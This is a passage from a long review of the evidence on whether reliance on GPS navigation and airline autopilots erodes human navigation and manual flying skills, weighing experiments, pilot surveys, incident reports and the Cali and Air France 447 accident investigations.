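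Spoken directions can also interfere with learning. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, cite a simulated driving experiment by Fenech and colleagues in which people who heard turn-by-turn directions were worse at recognising scenes from the route and took longer to drive it again. In another experiment, *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* compared a tool that displayed the route with a paper map that did not. People using the tool just followed the route and remembered the scenes along it poorly.

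In a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, people given turn-by-turn guidance made fewer wrong turns than those using a map or compass, but learned less about the layout of the area.

Experiments on whether GPS use reduces spatial learning have had mixed results. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies, including six experiments that tested what people knew about an area. GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. However, in one of the two experiments where they did better, they could use the device during the test. In the other, they drew more paths on their maps than people who had asked for directions, but did no better on landmarks.

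Miola and colleagues then combined results from 18 of the studies.

| What researchers measured | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Success in finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |

The first correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. It combines experiments on learning a particular place with surveys of people's everyday GPS use, so it doesn't measure how much ability anyone has lost. The second result is weak evidence about unaided navigation because most of the experiments measured performance while people were using the device. Miola and colleagues judged about 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

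The experiments comparing GPS with maps show that people guided by GPS sometimes learn less about a route, which is different from losing the ability to navigate. Most participants used the device for only a few short trips, far too little to erode an ability they had built up over years.

In *Lost or lasting?*, researchers tested people two years after they had followed a real route once with a mobile map. Their memory of the route had declined, although several aspects of it were still better than chance. Greater reliance on GPS predicted poorer memory for distances but no other decline.

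### Brain activity with and without instructions

Brain scans show that following instructions uses the hippocampus less than choosing a route does. For *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future* (2017), Javadi, Emo and colleagues taught 24 people the streets of Soho in London. The next day, the participants watched ten films of journeys through the area while in a scanner. In five films they chose the way at each junction, and in the other five the researchers told them which button to press.

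While people were navigating, activity in the right rear part of the hippocampus rose when they entered a street with more onward connections than the last one and fell when they entered one with fewer. The researchers found no such pattern when people were following instructions.

Some films included forced detours. At these points, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, increased with the number of options just beyond the next junction. In an earlier review, *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, Spiers and Gilbert (2015) found that the prefrontal cortex consistently responds to detours, while the hippocampus does not. Getting around a closed road therefore seems to require planning as well as a cognitive map.

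The Soho study recorded brain activity during a single session, so it cannot show whether years of following instructions weaken the hippocampus. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, looked for changes over three months. Seventeen people used glasses with built-in GPS guidance, and 16 others walked without GPS.

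The study found no difference between the two groups in how their unaided navigation of a virtual city changed over the three months. Resting brain scans suggested that connections between the hippocampus and some other regions had weakened slightly in the group with the glasses and strengthened in the other. But the researchers tested 63 connections of the right hippocampus and found six changes, when about three would be expected by chance. They called this part of the study exploratory.

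The study is also weak evidence that guidance does no harm. The participants wore the glasses with GPS guidance for an average of only 15 hours while walking or cycling, and the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. For example, they put people who already wore ordinary glasses in the control group.

### Fifty drivers in two virtual mazes

Dahmani and Bohbot studied much longer GPS use among people who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They recruited 60 people and analysed data from 50, whose average age was 27.6. They interviewed each person about how their GPS use had changed over the years and estimated lifetime hours of use from the answers. Two questionnaires measured how often people relied on GPS in different situations and how dependent on it they felt.

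The participants then explored two virtual mazes. In the first, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. The researchers showed the paths in neighbouring pairs, and one path in each pair led to a hidden object. Participants could learn either the position of the correct path ("a bit to the right of the pyramids") or a response ("when I see the pyramids, go left").

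Once people had learned the maze, the researchers paired the paths differently but left the objects in place, so a path that had been on the left of its pair could now be on the right. People who had learned the path's position could still find it, while those who had learned to go left would take the wrong path. The change is a rough laboratory equivalent of a road closure. The second of the two test rounds also showed whether people had learned from their mistakes in the first.

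The second maze had eight paths. People collected objects from four of them and then had to find the remaining objects without revisiting those paths. Afterwards, they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it. The researchers scored these explanations from 0, for a list of turns without landmarks, to 3, for using the relationships between several landmarks.

People with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse in the first round with rearranged pairs (a correlation of −0.22) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). Their explanations suggested less use of a cognitive map (−0.20), and they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). Each correlation corresponds to 4% to 7% of the variation between people.

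However, heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as the others and didn't make more mistakes while learning the second. They seem to have differed mainly in how they solved the mazes, and their approach could become a disadvantage when something changed.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Dahmani and Bohbot expected GPS use to be harmful, so they used one-sided tests, and 9 of their 33 correlations were significant. In the usual two-sided test, a correlation among 50 people has to be at least about 0.28 in either direction to be significant. Only one of the nine is that large, a correlation of −0.33 between feeling dependent on GPS and performance in the second rearranged round.

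### Thirteen drivers three years later

Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a follow-up, and by the time they invited everyone back, many participants had moved away or were unreachable. Thirteen returned, on average 3.2 years after the first test. The researchers compared changes in these participants' performance with their GPS use between the two tests, adjusting for each person's first score and earlier GPS habits.

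The table shows six of the eleven measures. An asterisk marks the correlations that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant. None of the correlations for the other five measures was significant.

| Change in performance | Hours of GPS use since first test | Increase in GPS reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the first maze | 0.12 | 0.62* |
| Score in the second rearranged round | −0.68* | −0.47* |
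| Map drawing | −0.52* | −0.64* |
| Landmarks used | −0.32* | −0.01 |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.57 | −0.67* |
| Use of a cognitive map, from explanations | −0.27 | 0.19 |

Many of these correlations are large, but a sample of 13 people is too small to estimate the size of an effect precisely. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.6 in a sample that size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.87. GPS use could therefore be associated with less than 1% of the differences between people or with about 75%. Adjusting for two other factors, as the researchers did, widens the interval further and lowers its bottom end almost exactly to zero.

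Results from such a small sample are also unstable. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, and the correlation of −0.32 for landmarks used was significant, but the stronger correlation of −0.57 for landmarks noticed was not.

The researchers found seven significant results among the 22 correlations, compared with about one expected by chance, and all seven pointed towards harm. This is suggestive, but the measures overlap, so one or two unusual people could have affected several of them at once.

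The correlations also don't show whether anyone's memory got worse. People often do better when they repeat a test, as some of the returning airline pilots did with the holding pattern. The same correlations would appear if everyone had improved on the mazes but heavy GPS users had improved less.

### Whether poor navigators simply use GPS more

People who get lost easily have a good reason to buy a navigation device. This could produce a link between GPS use and poor spatial memory even if the device did no harm.

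Dahmani and Bohbot used a questionnaire on people's sense of direction to try to rule out the possibility that poor navigators were using GPS to compensate. They reasoned that, if so, people with a poor sense of direction should have used GPS for more hours. The correlation between sense of direction and hours of GPS use was only 0.07, so they concluded that GPS use had probably caused heavier users' poorer spatial memory.

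This check works only if people know how well they navigate, and in this study they did not seem to. Their self-ratings were not significantly related to any measure in the second maze. In the first maze, people with higher self-ratings learned faster but did slightly worse once the pairs changed. The questionnaire could therefore have missed people whose weak spatial memory had led them to use GPS. In the follow-up, the interval for the correlation between GPS hours and change in sense of direction ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so it is consistent with almost any correlation.

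Topete and colleagues found that, among 249 participants, mostly students, those who rated their sense of direction lower reported using turn-by-turn directions more (correlation −0.46). Sixty-one of the participants also learned the layout of a virtual campus. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse on this task (−0.34), but the correlation between performance and reported use of turn-by-turn directions was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.23).

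If lack of practice caused the poor performance, the amount of guidance people used should predict their performance at least as well as how much they felt they needed it. With a group of 61, the two correlations are too similar to show which is stronger, and people may not report their habits accurately. Topete and colleagues also found that people used every GPS function less in places they knew better, so even heavy users were probably getting some practice.

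In a 2019 study by Ishikawa, which Topete and colleagues summarise, people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered the shape of routes less well. These links remained after Ishikawa controlled for sense of direction and spatial aptitudes such as mental rotation. The test had only three trials, however, so each person's score was not very reliable.

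Causation could run in both directions. People who lack confidence may use a device, get less practice and become even less confident, as Topete and colleagues and Miola and colleagues both suggest. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers to use or avoid guidance for a year or more and test their unaided navigation before and after.

### Older drivers who use satellite navigation

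A much larger British study, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025), found no link between how often people used satellite navigation and how well they did on tests of spatial ability. The researchers, led from the University of East Anglia, used online and media advertising to recruit 895 people aged 65 or over who drove at least once a week. The drivers' average age was 71, and none had a diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment.

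The participants reported how often they used satellite navigation, in which situations, and how much they drove. They also took online cognitive tests. The Virtual Supermarket Task measured how well they could keep track of locations relative to themselves and within the layout of the shop. A picture test measured how well they recognised images and remembered the context in which they had seen them.

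About 82% used satellite navigation, most commonly for the whole of a journey to a new destination. Users drove more than non-users.

| Group | Driving days per week | Miles per year |
|---|---|---|
| Users (737) | 4.3 | 6,923 |
| Non-users (158) | 3.9 | 5,475 |

Frequent users of satellite navigation rated their own sense of direction lower but did not score worse on any of the cognitive tests. People who used guidance throughout familiar journeys, arguably the most dependent group, had the best average score for orientation within the shop, although the groups did not differ significantly on this test. The only significant difference linked to how people used the device was in remembering the context of pictures, where those who kept it as a backup in case they forgot the route did worse than non-users.

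Among drivers with poorer scores for orientation within the shop, the 161 who used satellite navigation drove an average of 6,388 miles a year, compared with 4,994 for the 44 who did not. Morrissey and colleagues concluded that it can help older people with poor wayfinding ability to keep driving. The University of Exeter's *How GPS helps older drivers stay on the roads* makes the stronger claim that the devices "help keep older drivers on the roads for longer".

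The study can't show that, because the researchers questioned people only once. Someone who often drives to unfamiliar places needs satellite navigation more, so the extra driving could have come first. Users also had more of the other in-car technologies, such as cruise control, and may have differed from non-users in income or enthusiasm for driving. Everyone in the sample was still driving regularly, so the study has no data on people who had given up driving, whether or not they had used a device.

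For the same reason, the study cannot rule out harm. Good navigators might use satellite navigation because they travel more, which could hide a small decline in their ability. The study's measure of use was also rough, with answers ranging from "rarely" to "every time I drive".

Age may explain part of the difference from the Montreal results. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that older people formed their spatial abilities before satellite navigation became common in the 2000s. If so, later reliance on it may have had little effect on those abilities. Younger drivers may have started using guidance before they had much practice at finding their own way, so any weakness could be partly due to never having fully learned the skill. But the two studies used different tests, so comparing them cannot establish whether age explains any of the difference.

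None of these studies tested whether satellite navigation contributes to dementia. Difficulty finding one's way is among the earliest signs of Alzheimer's disease, according to *Distinct aging-related profiles of allocentric knowledge recall following navigation*, so the disease might lead people in its early stages to use the devices more.

### From a virtual maze to a real road

A virtual maze leaves out much of what driving involves. People in the Montreal study could see distant landmarks from a central platform, whereas a driver has to work out a city's layout from streets seen one at a time. A driver also feels the car turn, reads road signs and watches the traffic. Topete and colleagues note that people's ability to learn a place from a screen only partly matches their ability to learn a real one.

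Some evidence comes from real places. Topete and colleagues cite an undergraduate thesis by Zhou, which found that GPS dependence and use were related to how efficiently people found their way outdoors, took shortcuts and pointed to places. Much of the real-world research involves pedestrians, including a neighbourhood study of 45 people by Ying, Hilton and colleagues (2025), *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge*. In GAMESlab's *A comparison of drivers’ spatial learning with a paper map*, people were randomly assigned to use Google Maps or a paper map while driving their own cars through an unfamiliar neighbourhood. That design can show what drivers learn about one neighbourhood, but not how years of guidance affect their ability to learn others.

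Researchers have rarely tested what happens when the device stops working. Miola and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how people find their way without GPS after using it. Fenech's experiment came fairly close by having participants repeat a simulated drive without the spoken directions. In a virtual town, Hejtmánek and colleagues found that people who had spent more time looking at a GPS-like map later took longer routes without it. Both experiments used places that people had only just learned. A more direct test would be to switch off the device during a real drive and compare habitual users with people who normally find their own way.

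Such a test would also need to include familiar and unfamiliar places. Even an excellent navigator has no cognitive map of a strange town and needs road signs, a paper map or directions from someone else. Drivers who have always followed satellite navigation instructions may get lost in their home city because they never learned its layout, even if they could still learn it.

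## Surveys, flight data and incident reports

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who knew researchers were testing them. Airline pilots also provide evidence in their ordinary work, through surveys, the data their aircraft record on every flight, and the reports some of them make of their own mistakes. These sources cover far more pilots than the simulator tests do. They show that many pilots get little manual practice and that some airlines discourage it, but they are poor evidence on whether skills have declined.

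### What airlines allow

The largest survey is *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. IATA sent 42 questions to more than 8,000 people in the industry, and 5,650 pilots started answering, 56% of them captains. Many skipped later questions, and only 3,358 rated their own flying. IATA doesn't explain how it chose the recipients. Pilots with strong views on manual flying were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire, whether they hand-fly a lot or resent not being allowed to.

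Overall, 36% said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without any limitations. The answers varied widely by region.

| Region | Pilots answering | Manual flying allowed without limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,584 | 57% |
| North America | 222 | 55% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 697 | 38% |
| Asia Pacific | 1,020 | 29% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1,346 | 13% |

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on who replied. About a quarter of the pilots worked in the Middle East and North Africa, and without them the figure would be 44%. North American pilots made up only 4% of the sample, so the survey is a poor guide to practice there.

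Pilots may also have understood "without any limitations" differently, since nearly every airline has some limits. Some pilots described bans on hand flying above 10,000 feet, on turning off the automatic thrust, or on raw data approaches.

Pilots could choose several answers to a later, more detailed question about policy. Of the 4,044 who replied, 58% said their airline encouraged manual flying for practice when conditions were suitable. But 31% said they were supposed to engage the autopilot as soon as possible after take-off and leave it on as long as possible during the approach. In the Middle East and North Africa, more pilots chose the second answer than the first.

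### How much of a flight pilots fly by hand

Some pilots told IATA that they engage the autopilot at about 400 or 500 feet after take-off, while many said they wait until between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. Most said they disconnect it at a set height on the approach, generally about 1,000 feet. IATA collected these answers as free text and did not publish counts.

It did count how many pilots never flew an approach with particular systems off.

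| Systems turned off | Pilots answering | Never flew an approach this way |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 3,276 | 614 (19%) |
| Autopilot and automatic thrust | 3,155 | 1,375 (44%) |
| Autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director | 3,113 | 1,650 (53%) |

Pilots probably interpreted the question in the first row differently. Airline pilots make most landings by hand, so very few can always leave the autopilot on until touchdown. The 614 pilots probably counted only approaches they had flown by hand for some distance, while the 526 who answered "100%" may have counted the last few hundred feet. The last row is less ambiguous, because a pilot has to decide to turn everything off. It suggests that about half of these pilots got no raw data practice on approaches in ordinary flying. This fits the 747 experiment, in which few pilots still practised raw data flying.

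According to a much-quoted estimate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. The estimate appears in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. Senior FAA officials gave the auditors the figure but said that no industry-wide analysis existed to validate it. Only two of the nine randomly chosen US airlines that the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

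The pilots' answers to IATA suggest that the autopilot is on for more than 90% of a long flight. If a plane climbs at 2,500 feet a minute and takes four minutes to land from 3,000 feet, a pilot who engages the autopilot at 500 feet and disconnects it at 1,000 feet on the descent flies by hand for about two minutes. A pilot who waits until 10,000 feet to engage it and disconnects it at 3,000 feet flies by hand for about eight minutes.

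| Hand flying per flight | Share of a one-hour flight | Share of a ten-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3% | 0.3% |
| 8 minutes | 13% | 1.3% |

The FAA's figure may also include time when pilots fly by hand with automatic thrust, since they are still using automation. Either way, a percentage of flight time is a poor measure of practice, because the ten-hour flight in the table includes exactly as much hand flying as the one-hour flight.

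Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to restrict it to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. A pilot who conducts official proficiency checks told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during a check, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pilot can therefore pass these checks without showing much manual skill.

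### Reluctance to turn off the autopilot

In the IATA survey, 1,269 of 3,452 pilots (37%) said they had at some time been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot. IATA's commentary describes these pilots as if they habitually hesitated to take over, but IATA asked only whether this had ever happened. A tired pilot approaching a busy airport in poor visibility has good reason to leave the autopilot on. Some pilots cited a lack of practice or confidence, and others cited company rules or fear of punishment.

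IATA also asked what pilots would do if they lost track of the situation with the autopilot on. About 79% preferred to keep the automation engaged until they had recovered. Asked why, 96% of those who answered chose reducing workload and only 5.7% (155 pilots) chose lack of confidence in their manual flying. They could choose more than one reason, and some may not have wanted to admit to a lack of confidence. Still, the answers suggest that most of these pilots keep the autopilot on to gain time to think, which is different from automation dependency.

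### How pilots rate themselves

About 68% of the pilots rated their manual flying as good or very good, 29% as average, and fewer than 4% as weak or insufficient. IATA notes that instructors' grades in simulator sessions were lower, but gives no figures. Gillen's 30 pilots were also confident, but on average they scored below certificate standard, so self-ratings are weak evidence of actual skill.

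Pilots' answers about particular tasks may be more useful. Asked where they felt less competent, 45% chose handling failures of the flight controls, 32% chose flying at high speed and high altitude, and only 9% chose basic control of pitch and thrust. Pilots seldom practise the first two on ordinary flights. Only 168 of 3,778 reported recent manual flying in high-altitude cruise, where the rules generally require the autopilot because aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Many pilots may therefore never have learned to handle an airliner well at that height, so their lack of confidence may not be a sign of skill decay.

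According to IATA, the survey confirmed that a significant number of pilots had experienced a decline in their manual skills. However, the survey had no question about whether pilots' own skills had declined. In the closest question, pilots ranked factors that could cause a decline. Airline policies favouring automation received the most first-place rankings (1,129), followed by lack of practice (762). These rankings show what pilots think causes skills to decline, but they do not measure how many pilots have lost skills.

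*The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots* (Puentes, 2011) reports that 43% of pilots in a 1998 Australian survey said their manual skills had declined since they began flying advanced aircraft. Pilots are well placed to notice that hand flying has become more tiring or less smooth, but those surveyed had to judge the change from memory.

### What airline managers know

In late 2025 Sunjoo Advani, who runs the training consultancy International Development of Technology, presented a survey of airlines in a talk prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. The survey reached heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. Halldale's article says 23 airlines took part, but its summary says 22. If each airline gave one answer, 23 fits the results better. The article reports figures of 30% and 17%, which match seven and four airlines out of 23, but no whole number out of 22 rounds to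 either percentage.

Thirty percent of the airlines, which would be about seven, admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' proficiency in manual flying. All the European airlines said they did know, though Advani questioned some of their answers. Some had said that their safety department monitored pilots, which Advani thought the training department should do.

With so few airlines, one or two different answers would noticeably change the percentages. The managers were also describing their own organisations and had some reason to make them look competent. The survey suggests that some airlines don't know how well their pilots fly by hand, but it doesn't show how well those pilots fly.

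Managers described pilots who avoid manual flying because they fear that flight data monitoring will flag a deviation. Pilots made the same complaint in the IATA survey, where one wrote that monitoring "is used to punish pilots". Neither survey measured how many pilots felt this way. Managers also commented that less experienced pilots practised manual flying less than experienced ones.

Advani announced a completely anonymous survey for 2026, which might produce franker answers, but does not appear to have published any results.

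### What recorded flights show

Flight recorders avoid some of the problems of surveys because they capture what pilots actually did on ordinary flights. Advani said that at one airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots began making large rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Halldale's summary describes these inputs as "excessive and cyclic", meaning the pilots pushed the pedals back and forth.

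The rudder swings the nose left and right. Airliners damp this motion automatically, so pilots normally need little rudder except to straighten the aircraft for a crosswind landing or after losing an engine. Repeated large inputs earlier in the approach suggest poor technique. The landings were not necessarily flagged as bad, so monitoring only for poor landings could have missed the problem. This is the pattern one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

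But the finding covers one period at one airline. Without earlier recordings, it cannot show whether the pilots once used the rudder better. They may have learned the habit in training or brought it from another aircraft type. Halldale also doesn't report the number of pilots, the wind conditions or what counted as a large input. Ebbatson found that pilots with more years on less automated aircraft used the rudder more gently, which is consistent with the idea that some newer pilots never learned good technique. To test for skill decay, the airline would need recordings of the same pilots over several years.

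Advani also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, and said the case was not unique. Direct law is a backup mode in which the flight control computers no longer stabilise the aircraft in the usual way. Pilots almost never use it on ordinary flights, so difficulty with it is not good evidence about normal manual flying.

Fear of monitoring can also distort the data. Suppose an airline's pilots hand-fly 1,000 approaches in a year and 20 trigger a flag. The next year the pilots are nervous about being monitored and hand-fly only 300, of which 9 trigger a flag. An airline that counts only flags would see a fall of more than half and think its pilots had improved, even though the rate per hand-flown approach had risen from 2% to 3%.

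Aviation bodies have made broader claims about what the data show. In a safety alert covered in AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA said flight operations data showed "an increase in manual handling errors". The US pilots' union says safety data show that manual proficiency is eroding, according to Flying's *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills*. Neither article gives the underlying figures. Readers would need to know how many errors pilots made and how much manual flying they did in each period to judge these claims.

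### Incident reports from old and new cockpits

Puentes looked for a decline in pilots' skills in voluntary incident reports and did not find one. The reports came from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and which gives pilots some protection from punishment when they describe their own mistakes. Puentes compared two sets of reports about approaches or landings. Airline pilots flying aircraft with traditional cockpits filed the 998 reports from 1993–94, and pilots flying aircraft with advanced cockpits filed the 930 from 2009–10.

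Puentes then read the accounts to find unstabilised approaches that pilots had flown by hand, with both the autopilot and automatic thrust off. An approach is unstabilised if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or off its path when it should be settled for landing. Puentes excluded cases in which weather, air traffic control, a collision warning or fatigue might have been the cause.

| Cockpit | Period | Reports | Hand-flown unstabilised approaches |
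|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 1993–94 | 998 | 36 (3.6%) |
| Advanced | 2009–10 | 930 | 30 (3.2%) |

The difference was far from statistically significant, but the counts are too small to rule out a real difference. A 95% confidence interval calculated from them runs from a share 44% lower in advanced cockpits to a share 44% higher.

A bigger problem is that the study measured shares of reports rather than shares of approaches. If pilots in 2009–10 flew half as many approaches by hand, and their reporting habits had not changed, the same share of reports would mean that each hand-flown approach was about twice as likely to go wrong. Without a count of hand-flown approaches, the study can't show whether pilots were equally skilled or were less skilled but flew by hand less often. The reports on different cockpits also came from different periods, between which training and airline procedures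 changed. Puentes called the results inconclusive.

In a second comparison, Puentes used reports from 2001 to 2010 to compare international and domestic flights, which is relevant to the gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots in the Airbus simulator tests. Among reports classed as unstabilised approaches, 12 of 83 on international flights (14%) were hand-flown, compared with 42 of 455 on domestic flights at major US airlines (9%). This difference was not significant either, and it is partly an artefact of the method, because Puentes kept reports that mentioned fatigue in the international group but excluded them from the domestic one.

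Changes in reporting could affect any of these results. Pilots may report a mistake to gain protection from punishment or to help others, or they may not report it at all. NASA also chooses which reports to analyse fully and publish, and in 2010 it chose about 5,500 of the more than 58,000 it received. If pilots or analysts became more interested in unstabilised approaches between 1993 and 2010, the share of such reports could have risen without any change in how pilots flew.

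In a voluntary poll in August and September 2026, 24.2% of the European pilots who answered said they usually kept flying without reporting fatigue when it made them unfit for duty (EconoTimes, *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported*, 2026). The poll did not cover handling errors, but pilots who fear the consequences of admitting fatigue may also be slow to admit that they flew badly.

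Puentes's reports show a clearer difference in navigation. Pilots lined up with the wrong runway or airport in at least 64 of the 998 reports from traditional cockpits, compared with 9 of the 930 from advanced cockpits. The same weaknesses apply, but a sevenfold difference is harder to explain by reporting habits alone, and a moving map makes this mistake easier to catch. The advanced-cockpit reports also included 35 incidents in which the automation did something the crew did not expect, often because it had changed mode or the crew had selected the wrong mode.

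In one of the newer reports, the autopilot disconnected by itself about 1,200 feet above the ground and part of the flight director's guidance disappeared. The first officer, who was flying, asked the captain, "what do I do now?" The captain told the first officer to continue on raw data and helped correct the approach after the aircraft drifted above the glide slope. The first officer had flown commuter aircraft for several years before joining the airline, so may once have been good at flying on raw data. It is unclear from the report whether the skill had faded, had never been strong, or was briefly disrupted by surprise.

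## Accident investigations

After a fatal accident, investigators usually have flight data, cockpit voice recordings and the pilots' training records, so they can learn much more than they could from a pilot's voluntary report. Official investigations of three airline accidents, in 1995, 2009 and 2013, describe crews who failed at tasks that automation normally did for them. The evidence of missing training, confusion and overload is stronger than the evidence of faded skills, because nobody had measured how well these pilots did the same tasks earlier in their careers.

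### A wrong beacon near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, nearly two hours late. The approach runs between mountains. Cali had no radar, so the controller knew the aircraft's position only from the crew's reports. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, describes no fault in the aircraft before the impact.

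The controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, the beacon where the approach began. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered the direct route in the flight management computer. The computer then removed every waypoint between the aircraft and Cali from the display, including Tulua, and the crew flew past the beacon without realising it.

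The controller also offered the crew a different runway, which they could approach directly from the north. They accepted, and the plane crashed five minutes later. In that time they had to descend quickly, find the new chart and set up an approach they had not prepared.

One of the pilots then tried to direct the aircraft to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The chart labelled Rozo "R", but typing R into the computer brought up a list of twelve beacons that did not include it, because the database stored it only under its full name. The first on the list was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, 132 miles from Cali, with the same letter and radio frequency. The pilot selected Romeo without checking it or getting the other pilot's agreement, both of which the airline required. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending.

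The pilots soon knew something was wrong. The first officer asked where they were, and the captain kept looking for the Tulua beacon in the computer. By then they had passed it, and the display showed beacons behind the aircraft only if a pilot asked for them.

The captain told the controller that they were 38 miles from Cali and asked whether to go to Tulua next. Tulua is about 43 miles from Cali, so the captain's figure suggested that they had already passed it. Comparing the two distances is part of keeping track of a flight, which the 747 pilots in Casner's simulator had so much trouble doing.

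The crew turned right towards the runway, but high ground was now in the way. A terrain warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The first officer applied full power and raised the nose, as the airline's procedure required. But neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had extended to descend faster, and the procedure did not mention them. An initial study found that retracting them promptly could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point of impact, perhaps enough to clear the ridge.

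Aeronautica Civil named four probable causes. The crew planned and flew the approach badly and used the automation inadequately. They continued the approach despite many signs that they should abandon it. They lost track of their height and of where they were relative to the terrain and the radio beacons. They did not "revert to basic radio navigation" when navigating by computer became confusing.

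The crew had a usable fallback. About two minutes before the impact, the cockpit recorder picked up Morse code resembling Tulua's identification signal, which suggests that the beacon was working and that the crew had tuned a receiver to it. The crew also had charts on board.

The captain had probably learned to navigate by beacon, having started flying in 1963, flown military transports and commanded the older Boeing 727. But neither pilot seems to have known how the computer's database worked. Pilots learned to operate the computer well enough to pass a flight check, but their training covered little of the logic behind it.

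The investigators also described something close to skill decay. They wrote that pilots who rely only on the computer's displays can "over time" lose the ability to tell quickly that a beacon is behind them, and they thought this partly explained the crew's trouble with Tulua. This is plausible, but they had no record of how well either pilot had navigated by beacon before moving to the 757.

The recordings better support their other explanation, that the crew had too much to do and stress probably narrowed the captain's attention to the search for Tulua. Confusion about the computer usually cleared up after a few more entries, so the captain had reason to keep trying. Pilots with good radio navigation skills could have made the same mistake if they never stopped to use those skills.

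The investigators thought it likely that the Cali pilots had taken an American Airlines course that covered this danger, so the warning had apparently not been enough. More than 95% of the airline's pilots attended the course, which used the example of a Thai Airways crew who flew into a mountain near Kathmandu in 1992 while trying to work out their position with the flight management computer. American had also begun advising crews to disengage the computer when it made a situation more confusing.

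### Lost airspeed over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447 is one of the accidents most often linked to the loss of manual flying skills. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers could no longer identify the correct reading, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

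The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls, makes large roll corrections and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
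| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display recovers, with the aircraft near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the flying copilot adds thrust but keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

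At first, the aircraft needed very little control input. The investigators simulated what would have happened if the copilot had not touched the controls and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The copilot's inputs caused the steep climb, which used up the aircraft's speed.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The BEA suggested several reasons. Two short warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have made it seem unreliable. The copilots may have mistaken the shaking of a stall for a sign of flying too fast. The flight director's bars also disappeared, then came back and at times indicated that the nose should go up.

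The design of the stall warning made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so it stopped even though the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to set it off.

The investigators listed "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" among the factors that explained the accident. The same item included the lack of training in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. At cruising height, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller than near the ground, so pilots have to move the controls more gently. Airline pilots rarely fly by hand at that height, and these copilots had not trained for it.

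This line is better evidence that the copilots had never learned the skill than that they had lost it, although Veitch and colleagues quote it as evidence that skill degradation was a key factor in the crash. The distinction affects the remedy, because more hand-flown landings would give a pilot very little practice at controlling an airliner at 35,000 feet.

Both copilots' ability to recognise a stall may have declined. They had practised stalls in a simulator during their initial training on the Airbus A320, one in 1998 and the other in 2004, but apparently not since. They may also never have learned to recognise an unexpected stall in cruise, because the exercises took place at about 10,000 feet and the trainees knew that the warning was coming. The investigators allowed for both possibilities when they wrote that current training limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic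 flying skills.

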